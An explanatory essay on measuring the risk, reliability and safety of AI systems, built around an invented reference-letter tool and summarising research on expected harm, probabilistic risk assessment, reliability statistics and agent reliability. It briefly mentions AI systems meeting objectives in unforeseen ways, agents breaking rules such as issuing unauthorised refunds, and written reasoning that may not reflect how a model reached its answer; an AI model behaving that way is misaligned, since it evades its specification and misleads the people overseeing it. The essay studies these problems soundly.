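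The probability of harm should already include the chance that someone catches the problem first, so it is reasonable to worry more about a problem that nobody would notice. If managers caught and rewrote half of the stereotyped letters (an invented share), the expected loss would fall from 20 jobs to ten. Multiplying the ten by a separate score for detectability would count the managers' work twice. Detection after the harm can reduce its severity, since a company that soon learns of a lost job may be able to put things right. A separate score for detectability is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for measuring risk.

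### What one total leaves out

Even a correct calculation of expected harm can leave out something people care about. An imaginary rival to the letter tool never writes a stereotyped letter, but each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a faulty update will insert a false accusation of theft into its letters. If that happened, 20,000 people would lose a job. Both tools have an expected loss of 20 jobs a year. After ten years, though, the rival would probably have caused no job losses, since the chance of the accident in that time is only about 1 per cent.

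In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick addressed this problem by proposing that risk assessors answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk is the full list of answers, and each entry gives a scenario, its probability and its consequence. The company's tool would have an entry for stereotyped letters that lead to the loss of about 20 jobs in almost any year, and the rival would have one for a false accusation with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to the loss of 20,000. Calculating the expected loss from the list discards the separate scenarios, probabilities and consequences.

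The list doesn't settle which tool is better. If thousands of companies used each tool for many years, about the same number of people would lose a job with either one, so someone who cares only about the average could consider the tools equal. But 20,000 people who all lose jobs at once may find it far harder to get new ones than 20 people would. If so, the severity figure is too low, because the accident is more than 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary year with the company's tool. Raising that figure would bring the expected value into line with most people's judgement. Those who would still prefer the company's tool after that correction are averse to catastrophe for its own sake, and an average can't account for that preference.

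Nassim Taleb makes a related complaint, that extreme events are more common than the bell curve implies. *Definitions and Terminology* reasonably responds that an expected value doesn't depend on a bell curve and can include extreme events with whatever probability is appropriate, though this only works for events that somebody has thought of.

AI companies tend to describe a catastrophe without giving its probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but Stelling and colleagues could not establish what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. None of the twelve companies in their review expressed its maximum acceptable risk as severity multiplied by probability. Without the probability, nobody can calculate whether a model's risk is within the limit.

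A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose half of the company's letters are about women, and only those contain the stereotyped wording (both assumptions are invented). Each letter about a woman then has a one in 5,000 chance of losing her a job, and a letter about a man has no such chance, so the average of one in 10,000 is wrong for both groups. If all 20 losses fell among 1,000 women returning from maternity leave, with one letter each, each woman's chance would be one in 50, but the company's total would still be 20.

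Some totals would hide the harm. When a panel turns down the woman, it normally hires someone else, so an assessor who counted only how many people had jobs would find no change. The woman has still been harmed, and someone else getting the job doesn't compensate her.

An assessor can avoid this by calculating the risk separately for each group. *Definitions and Terminology* allows for this, giving the example of people who live within ten miles of a plant. It also distinguishes the risk to one person from the risk to society as a whole. For instance, it puts an individual's chance of dying on German roads at roughly one in 15,000 a year. Separate figures can show that a burden is unequal but not whether it is fair, which is part of the question of who decides what is tolerable.

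### Probabilities that nobody knows

The formula needs a probability for every harm, but Leveson doubts that engineers can supply one for a design error. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that they can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of many valves, but have no such records for a mistake in a new design. The calculation may therefore omit the most important causes of an accident or include them only as guesses.

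Khlaaf makes a similar argument about software, whose failures are systematic, meaning they come from faults in how people made it rather than from random damage to a part. The problem is harder still for AI models, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

But a systematic fault can still have a measurable rate. The letter tool may write stereotyped wording every time it receives a certain kind of note about a woman. Only some of the managers' notes are of that kind, so the company can count how often the wording appears and arrive at the 2 per cent. The count is out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model or managers change how they write notes, and it doesn't cover hazards nobody has looked for. Leveson's objection is therefore strong for new systems and undiscovered faults, but much weaker for a known problem in a tool that has already produced thousands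 of letters.

Gutfraind and Bier set nearly the same limit on probabilistic methods. They find these methods useful when people know which outcomes to worry about and mainly need to estimate how likely each one is. The methods work badly when nobody can list the outcomes or when an adversary adapts to each new defence. For these cases, Gutfraind and Bier recommend strategies that don't need probabilities. They point to a catalogue that groups more than 100 of these strategies, from fields such as engineering, medicine and finance, into five families. The examples for the letter tool are invented.

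| Family of strategies | How it reduces risk | Example for the letter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The system can withstand surprises | If a check finds anything odd, the manager writes the letter himself |
| Reactive | People detect trouble early and respond | The personnel department compares men's and women's letters every month |
| Formal | A set procedure helps people find risks before launch | Analysts work through a checklist or an STPA |
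| Against adversaries | The defence allows for an opponent who adapts | Employees can't add text to their own personnel records |
| Long-term | Early decisions leave better choices for later | One department tries the tool for six months |

Gutfraind and Bier mention a test of the catalogue on a system that answered questions from a store of documents and sometimes made things up. The reviewers judged 15 per cent of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project. The project's team had already considered or adopted another 31 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that the catalogue gives people ideas they would otherwise have missed, but it doesn't show that those ideas reduce the number of false answers.

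A regulator can also take a precautionary approach and restrict something because it might do serious harm, before anyone has shown how likely the harm is. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the EU's approach to AI as precautionary. The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, but it prohibits some practices outright and lists uses that count as high-risk. A regulator can apply those rules without calculating the probability of harm for each product.

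These strategies can't determine how much protection is enough. The company could check its letters every month, every week or every day, but it has no reason to prefer one schedule without some idea of how many jobs are at stake. It also needs a rough judgement of likelihood to decide what to guard against, because otherwise it would have to prepare for even very unlikely events. Gutfraind and Bier accept that as data accumulate, probabilistic methods may reduce risk at lower cost. For the letter tool, it would make sense to start with a trial in one department and a monthly comparison, and to use the results to estimate the probabilities.

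### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Other researchers want to estimate the probabilities from the start, even for the most capable AI models. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in the American space industry during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries adopted it too. At a nuclear power station, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core, estimate how likely each sequence is, and add safeguards where they would help most.

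Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this method is difficult to apply to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates according to how the parts connect. Nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not imagine, such as by finding a new way to meet its objective. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

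Their version has three main parts. Assessors first search for hazards by systematically reviewing the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, instead of starting from a list of well-known dangers. They then trace the path between each hazard and a harm in society, working forward from the hazard and back from the harm. Finally, they estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

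The assessors choose a broad band of probabilities, such as one spanning a factor of ten, because there are no past cases from which to calculate anything more precise. As with the categories in a risk matrix, two risks in the same band can differ a great deal. But each band stands for a range of real quantities, so assessors can combine the bands without the arbitrary scores that put hazard B ahead of hazard A.

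The written assumptions may be more useful than the total. If a critic thinks that panels are swayed by 5 per cent of stereotyped letters instead of 1 per cent (both invented figures), she can change that step and see the expected loss rise to 100 jobs. She can't do that with a bare rating of "high". For an unprecedented catastrophe, however, most of the steps will be guesses, and their total can look much more certain on a report card than it is. The letter tool is an easier case, with a short path and thousands of letters to check, but even its range of 2.5 to 160 lost jobs spans three bands.

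## What reliability means for a language model

The company can measure its letter tool's reliability more easily than its risk, because it can check a letter against the specification without finding out what a recruiter does with it. But in writing about language models, "reliable" can mean that a system gives the same answer each time, that its answers are correct, or that it meets its specification.

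Consistency, correctness and meeting the specification often don't occur together. Suppose a manager submits the same notes to the letter-writing tool five times. If all five letters give the same wrong start date, the tool is consistent but incorrect. If every fact is right but two letters run onto a second page, those two don't meet the specification's one-page limit. And if the notes credit an employee with a project that someone else led, a letter that repeats this false claim still meets the specification, which requires it to cover the notes.

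Psychologists also call a test reliable when its scores are repeatable, which is close to consistency. In the working definition, reliability means meeting the specification, so consistency and correctness matter only as far as the specification requires them. The letter tool, for example, has to get the dates right every time but can vary its adjectives.

### Long runs without a failure

Let p be the probability that a system fails in a single use. If p stays the same and the uses don't affect each other, the chance of n uses without a failure is

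R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

In the invented figures for the letter tool, 200 of 200,000 letters fail, so p is 0.001. A manager who requests 20 letters a year has a 98 per cent chance of a year without a failure. For a department that requests 1,000 letters, the chance is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The whole company should expect about 200 failures. The description "99.9 per cent reliable" is therefore incomplete without the words "per letter".

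Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this formula to language models. They count tasks instead of messages, because the messages in a conversation affect each other, and they assume that the user starts a new chat for every task. Even then, failures may not be independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bad software update spoils 100 letters in one afternoon and the year's other 100 failures are scattered at random. The average is still one failure per 1,000 letters, but a department that requested none of its 1,000 letters that afternoon would have a 61 per cent chance of a year without a failure.

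Testers don't know p and have to estimate it. Suppose they run N independent tests and see no failures. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, they can set the chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 in 3/N comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If p were higher than 3/N, N tests would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. After 300 letters without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 1 per cent. To show that p is below 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000 letters without a failure. If one letter fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/N, and the company needs about 4,700 letters to show that p is below 0.1 per cent.

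### The same system for different users

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the requests people will actually make. Engineers call the mix of requests in actual use the operational profile. Suppose a system fails on 0.1 per cent of easy requests and 5 per cent of hard ones (invented figures), and two people use it:

| Share of hard requests | Failure rate | Chance of 100 requests without a failure |
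|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 5%) = 0.345% | 71 per cent |
| 50 per cent | (0.5 × 0.1%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 2.55% | 8 per cent |

Both people use the same software, but the one with more hard requests sees failures about seven times as often. In the letter tool, the hard requests might be letters for employees who left and came back, because the program looks up the wrong start date for them. A department that rehires the same people every summer would find the tool much less reliable than one whose staff never leave.

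Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found the same effect when they tested four models on coding and reading. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2 per cent on high-school-level multiple-choice questions. Its average is 87 per cent if one question in ten is multiple-choice, and 59 per cent if nine in ten are. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent, so the same change lowers its average only from 89 to 85 per cent. The researchers had no records of real use and made up the mixes of questions, so the results show how much the mix can matter, but not how reliable either model was for its users.

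HIP-LLM, short for hierarchical imprecise probability, is a method for estimating a language model's reliability. It is hierarchical because it groups related tasks, so results on one kind of coding also change the estimate for another kind, but not the estimate for reading. "Imprecise" means that it tries a range of beliefs the assessor might hold before testing, instead of choosing one. Statisticians can treat such beliefs as a few imaginary earlier tests.

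Suppose a system fails three of ten tests, and the assessor's beliefs count as one to three imaginary failures plus one to three imaginary successes. The estimated failure rate could be anywhere from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29 to 43 per cent. If the system instead fails 300 of 1,000 tests, the same beliefs give an estimate between 30.0 and 30.2 per cent. The width of the range shows how much the estimate depends on the assessor's assumptions.

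HIP-LLM doesn't seem to be more accurate than simpler methods. In a simulation, the researchers set the true success rate at 58.6 per cent and ran between 100 and 1,000 tests of each kind of task. Given the true mix of tasks, the simplest method estimated 57.8 per cent, and HIP-LLM gave a range of 57.4 to 58.2 per cent. Given the mix in the test data instead, the simplest method's error rose from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

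Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its graphs show all four models with an 80 to 87 per cent chance of succeeding at the next task, but GPT-4o's test scores average about 68 per cent under the paper's weights. This discrepancy doesn't alter the effect of the mix, which can be calculated from the scores without the graphs.

### From test results to a claim about reliability

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that anyone making a claim about a model's reliability has to state who will use the model and under what conditions. Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often users will meet them. A driving instructor looks for faults by returning to the manoeuvres a learner does badly, whereas an examiner wants to know how the learner will manage on ordinary roads. Many benchmarks are more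 like the instructor's lesson, because their designers choose difficult questions to expose weaknesses.

The number of faults that testers find can therefore be a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

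Even the wording and layout of a request can affect a language model's output. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Someone who tests the letter tool with notes in full sentences may learn little about how it handles notes like "hard worker, gd w clients". The experiment doesn't show how often such differences cause failures, because that depends on which formats people use.

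Zhao also explains how to turn test results into a decision, using a hypothetical customer-support service. Its owners will accept it only if they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure. They estimate a rate of 1.8 per cent from their tests, but the 95 per cent upper limit is 2.9 per cent. They should not accept the service yet, although its true failure rate may well be below 2.5 per cent. More tests could lower the limit, but only if they provide new information. Two thousand responses about the same few customers may provide much less information than 2,000 independent tests.

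The result, like the company's count of stereotyped letters, goes out of date when the service or its users change. Zhao presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that the complete method predicts how often a real service will fail.

Once a system is in use, its owners need to record how much people use it as well as how often it fails. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, illustrate this with self-driving cars that four companies tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted disengagements, occasions when a car leaves self-driving mode.

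| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further than the other companies' cars. Pan and colleagues also found that Cruise's rate fell by about 7 per cent a month and Pony AI's by about 14 per cent. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2 per cent a month, but this could have been chance.

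These are the only new measurements in their paper, and they are a rough guide even for cars. A disengagement can happen without a crash, and a dangerous moment isn't counted if the car stays in self-driving mode. Comparable records hardly exist for language models. Collections of AI incidents describe what went wrong but don't record how many uses went without incident, so Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from them.

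### The reliability of agents

Some researchers doubt that the engineers' definition can be applied as it stands to AI agents, which use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks such as changing a customer's booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, which leaves it unclear whether the agent failed. An agent may also come across web pages and instructions that nobody could have listed in advance, so it has no fixed operational profile. The websites, tools and data around it also keep changing.

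One proposal uses twelve measures of reliability, in four groups, instead of a single probability. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changes such as a reworded instruction or a broken tool. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as one against unauthorised refunds, and how serious the consequences are.

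To measure an agent's consistency, the researchers give it each task five times. If it succeeds in a share s of the attempts, its score for that task is (2s − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

It is useful to know how consistent an agent is across repeated attempts, as well as its success rate. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60 per cent chance of success on every attempt at any task (invented figures). They are equally likely to succeed on a single attempt at a random task. But if each attempts a random task ten times, the first agent has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding every time, and the second has a 0.6 per cent chance. People can also learn which tasks the first agent can't do and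 stop giving it those.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Even recent agents often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next. Most coped well when the researchers made some tools fail, but several did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the general-assistant tasks they were no better at predicting which tasks they would get wrong.

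The inconsistency is a problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. But the way the researchers measure consistency may account for part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. If a new model succeeds half the time on a task that the old model always failed, the consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0. Yet the new model is more reliable by the engineers' definition, because its chance of meeting the specification has risen from zero to one half.

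The two approaches suit different systems. The company can estimate a failure probability for the letter tool now, because the tool does one job, the company can record what its managers ask for, and a written specification lists what each letter must contain. For an agent that people can ask to do almost anything, a single probability would mean little, and separate measures of its behaviour are more informative. Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as a working substitute while researchers develop formal definitions for agents.

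### Whether reliability includes safety

These four papers differ on whether safety is part of reliability. Zhao separates the two because a system that makes many harmless errors can be unreliable without being dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also separate them, but add that the same statistics can be used for both when every possible failure would be catastrophic.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one of their four dimensions of reliability but leave it out of the overall score. They worry that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent. This is a good reason to report safety separately, but leaving it out makes the overall score easy to misread, because an agent's "reliability" score could rise while the agent became more dangerous.

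Pan and colleagues also count safety as part of reliability. They add recoverability (whether people can stop or reverse a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and restrict the system), for a total of six dimensions. A supplier who promises "high reliability" may therefore mean to include safety or not, so a customer has to ask. The working definition excludes safety, except for any safety requirements in the specification.

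Small tests also provide little evidence about rare dangers. Rabanser and colleagues report that serious violations were rare in the airline tasks. But even if an agent committed none in all 26 tasks, its probability of committing one on the next task of the same kind could still be as high as about 11 per cent, according to the formula for tests without a failure. Giving the agent each task five times doesn't help much, because repeated attempts at one task aren't independent tests.

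### What counts as a failure in open-ended text

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that language models in general have no specification, so researchers usually count factual errors or answers that differ from an expert's. The makers of a particular product can write a specification, but parts of it may still need interpretation. Anyone can check a date in a reference letter, but it is harder to say whether the letter covers the manager's notes if the manager wrote that an employee "led" an office move and the letter says she "helped with" it.

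How hard it is to judge whether a model has succeeded depends on the task. A programmer can run code against a set of tests, and a mathematical problem may have only one right answer. A legal analysis needs an expert to judge whether it has left out something important, and the right tone for an email depends partly on the person sending it. Even with code, people can choose different rules for what counts as success. In an experiment by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1 per cent of 257 programming problems at the first attempt. When they gave it three attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of them worked, the figure rose to 49.4 per cent.

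A refusal is harder to classify. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues of three families of language models. The models with extra training to follow instructions were right more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. Whether they were more reliable depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it can't support an answer and stops or asks a person for help. This makes sense for medical advice, where a wrong answer can be much worse than none. But a letter tool that refused every request would never fail by this standard, so the specification also needs to say when the tool must produce a letter. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, since a model that reaches the right dose by faulty reasoning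 may well give the next patient the wrong one. This rule is hard to apply because the reasoning a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer.

A person or program also has to judge whether each output is a failure, and that judgement can be wrong. Suppose the company checks its letters with a second language model that catches every real failure but also rejects 1 per cent of the good letters (an invented figure). If the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the measured rate will be about 1.1 per cent, and roughly ten of every eleven rejected letters will be good.

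Missed failures make a system look more reliable than it is. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people overlooked some of the models' errors, especially on difficult questions. If the company's reviewers miss half of all failures, 3,000 letters without a reported failure show that the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

Even with an agreed definition of failure and perfect checking, a simple count gives a typing error the same weight as a dangerous answer. In an invented example, the letter tool's 200 failures a year are all spelling mistakes. An update prevents 100 of them but causes five letters to state falsely that the employee was dismissed for theft. Failures fall from 200 to 105, so the tool has become more reliable, but a sensible company would still reject the update.

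One solution is to give serious failures more weight, as Rabanser and colleagues do in their safety score. They count a violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. They then multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a severe one in 1 per cent. These agents are equally safe only if four minor violations are as bad as one severe one. The severity scale also stops at 1, so deleting one customer's records can count as much as deleting everybody's.

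Zhao prefers to state a separate failure rate for each level of severity, or at least for the serious failures, which avoids the need for a common scale. But serious failures are usually rare, so measuring them takes many more tests. Five false accusations in 200,000 letters is a rate of one in 40,000, and the company would need about 120,000 letters without a false accusation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below that.

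The company could check all 120,000 letters for the word "theft". But the woman's letter would not stand out on any scale of severity, because it meets the specification.

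## Safety as a property of the whole system, and why reliability does not secure it

The company can't tell from a reliability figure whether its letter tool is safe. It first has to decide what "safe" means, because engineers and AI researchers use at least three definitions, and the same tool can be safe under one and unsafe under another.

### Three definitions of safety

The first full International AI Safety Report, published by 96 experts in early 2025, defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", such as giving users dangerous information, serving nefarious purposes, or malfunctioning with serious consequences in high-stakes settings. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so its definition concerns how much risk remains, regardless of the source. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines safety as the absence of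 accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses, and treats it as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it and the procedures they follow. Dobbe (2025) defends the same view for AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report.

Suppose the letter tool's model writes stereotyped drafts, but every manager removes the stereotypes before signing. The tool is unsafe by the glossary's definition, because the model still produces harmful outputs. It may well be safe by the other two definitions, because no recruiter sees the stereotyped wording. Now suppose the model's drafts are harmless, but managers add a line about the employee's plans to start a family. Women then lose jobs because of the added line, even though the model produced no harmful outputs.

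Dobbe objects most to where the experts drew the system's boundary. They defined a "system" as one or more models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the users. An assessor who accepts that boundary will think of a better filter, but probably not of training the managers, changing who signs the letters or banning the tool for some purposes. Dobbe grants that the glossary goes beyond outputs when it mentions nefarious purposes and high-stakes settings, neither of which an assessor can identify from the text alone.

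The loss of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987 is a good example of what a purely technical inspection can miss. The ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who was meant to check them had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividing walls, so the water ran to one side when the ship turned. Leveson's point is that the people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and set the timetable each decided sensibly on what they knew, and none of them could see how their decisions would combine. (The sleeping crewman is harder to describe as reliable.)

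A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. The risk was high even though nobody was hurt, so ISO/IEC's definition works better here than the literal absence of accidents, which would make that crossing safe. But Leveson's definition, unlike ISO/IEC's, helps an assessor see where to look for the risk. The working definition takes the tolerable level from ISO/IEC and the words "in its setting" from the system view.

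### Who decides what is tolerable

Engineers can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether people should accept it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls such questions "trans-scientific", a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Weinberg used it because scientists can inform the answer, but the question is also moral and political.

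The organisation that runs a system often determines whether it is safe. The Space Shuttle had over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that let the Shuttle fly with possible problems unresolved. Dulac and colleagues don't think this was simply reckless, since an organisation that waited to resolve every uncertainty would never launch anything. But NASA was also under pressure to launch. Before the Columbia accident, it gave Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch date for the space station.

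The company is in a similar position with its letter tool. The tool saves its managers' time, while its employees bear the risk of losing a job, so the company has an incentive to tolerate more risk than they would. Discrimination law removes part of the decision from the company. For the rest, the company's engineers can estimate that 20 jobs will be lost each year (an invented figure), but the employees have at least as good a claim as the engineers to judge whether 20 is too many.

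### The argument in symbols

Leveson's best-known claim on this subject is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Notation makes it easier to see when this holds.

Let S be the set of outputs that meet the specification, and H the set of hazardous outputs. The reliability of a single use is P(S), the probability that the output is in S. The hazard rate is P(H). Every hazardous output either meets the specification or doesn't, so

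P(H) = P(H and S) + P(H and not S)

The last term can't be larger than the failure rate, 1 − P(S). If S and H have no outputs in common, the middle term is zero, and the hazard rate can't exceed the failure rate. A tool that was 99.9 per cent reliable would then write at most one hazardous letter in 1,000. People who treat reliability as a guarantee of safety are assuming, usually without saying so, that S and H don't overlap.

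If they overlap, perfect reliability removes the last term and leaves the middle one. The hazard rate is then the share of outputs meeting the specification that are hazardous. That share could be close to zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on the system.

The letter tool's specification requires each letter to cover the points in the manager's notes. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1 per cent of the notes mention an employee's illness, perhaps to explain a gap between projects. A letter that discloses the illness to a new employer meets the specification but is hazardous. If the tool is perfectly reliable, its hazard rate from this cause is 1 per cent. If it omits the illness from a fifth of those letters, its reliability falls to 99.8 per cent and its hazard rate to 0.8 per cent. Fixing the omissions would therefore make the tool both more reliable and more dangerous.

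S changes only when somebody edits the specification, but H depends on the setting and can change as soon as the company starts sending the letters to different people.

The size of the overlap has to be established for each system, and for some it will be tiny. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson accepts that reliability engineering can make fairly simple electromechanical systems safer, since most of their accidents begin with a broken part.

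In Leveson's view, software is different because it can be "correct" and still unsafe. It may carry out a requirement that is dangerous for the larger system. The requirements may leave out something necessary for safety. Or the software may do something harmful that the requirements never mention. All three cases put outputs in the overlap between S and H.

### Flawed requirements

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it during its descent to Mars. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson reconstructs the most likely cause. The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled when the leg touched the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers understood this, but the software requirements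 didn't describe it, and the programmers made no allowance for it. When the software began using the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, it apparently treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

Leveson usually presents this as an accident in which nothing failed, because the legs and the software both did what their requirements said. But according to the same study, the software was also required to protect against a premature touchdown signal, and it arguably failed to, though the requirements document didn't specify which false signals to guard against. The official investigators speculated that the designers or a reviewer might have noticed this gap if they had known the reason for the requirement.

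A second difficulty is that the lander as a whole was not reliable, since NASA required it to land and it crashed. At most, the case shows that reliable components can make up an unreliable system.

In the white paper on safety engineering, Leveson describes a clearer case of software meeting a bad requirement, an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as required. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents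 into the air. Engineers who had foreseen this could have prevented it by having the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve, but better parts would not have helped.

Leveson gives a chemical plant as an example of a whole system that is reliable but unsafe. The plant always delivers its product, as its owners built it to do, while leaking toxic material that people nearby breathe in.

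*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model used in American healthcare to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure had introduced it, and predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced that bias more closely.

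Some evidence suggests that flawed requirements are a common source of danger. Leveson cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study covers only two spacecraft, and these were errors found in testing, not accidents. But it is better evidence than a list of famous crashes, because Lutz could compare the dangerous errors with the harmless ones.

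### Rare failures with grave consequences

A system can also be reliable and unsafe without any overlap between S and H, if its few failures are bad enough.

Bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. Patients under general anaesthetic routinely breathe much more oxygen than ordinary air contains, which can scar the lungs of someone who once took bleomycin, sometimes fatally. The anaesthetist therefore has to know about the treatment, which may have been many years ago and be recorded deep in the patient's notes. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, asked whether a language model that summarised the risks before an operation could score highly and still omit the bleomycin treatment.

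They built a demonstration in which one model plays the anaesthetist and writes a short risk brief from the patient's record. Other models play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own briefs. Another model compares the briefs and scores the anaesthetist's out of 100. There are 30 points for covering the specialist's risks, 30 for a list of critical items, 20 for correctness, and 10 each for ordering the risks correctly and recommending the right actions. A score of 90 or more counts as high agreement.

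Suppose a specialist model lists ten risks, including bleomycin, and the anaesthetist's brief covers the other nine perfectly. (The numbers are invented, but the scoring weights are from the demonstration.) If bleomycin isn't on the list of critical items, the brief loses three points for coverage and can still score 97. If it is, the system caps the score at 69 and calls for a human review. But the cap only works if somebody has put bleomycin on the critical list and the specialist model has found it in the record. If both models overlook it, the brief can score 100.

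Clegg and colleagues report no error rates, so their paper doesn't show that such omissions are common. They argue that the score can't detect them. An omission leaves no trace in the brief, and as they observe, the only way to check for one is to go back to the record.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital requires every brief to name any condition that could kill the patient under anaesthetic, and one brief in 10,000 omits such a condition. The system is 99.99 per cent reliable. If the hospital's staff used to miss such a condition only once in 50,000 patients, the new system has made surgery more dangerous. Greater reliability would help here, unlike at the chemical reactor, but it may be hard to achieve and even harder to demonstrate. It could be easier to add a safeguard for the particular danger. The clinician who advised on the demonstration remembered one such safeguard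 from the days of paper records, a sticker on the front of the patient's notes.

### A working component put to harmful use

Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition. An accurate system "may work perfectly" while people with malicious intent use it to marginalise a group.

Suppose a government wants to punish the 1,000 members of a banned trade union who joined a march. Software that recognises 70 per cent of them exposes 700 people, while software that recognises 99 per cent exposes 990. (These figures are invented, as Dobbe gives none.) Every improvement in the component makes the outcome worse. Elsewhere, the same improvement could protect innocent people, for instance by making the police less likely to arrest the wrong man, so its effect depends on who uses the software and for what.

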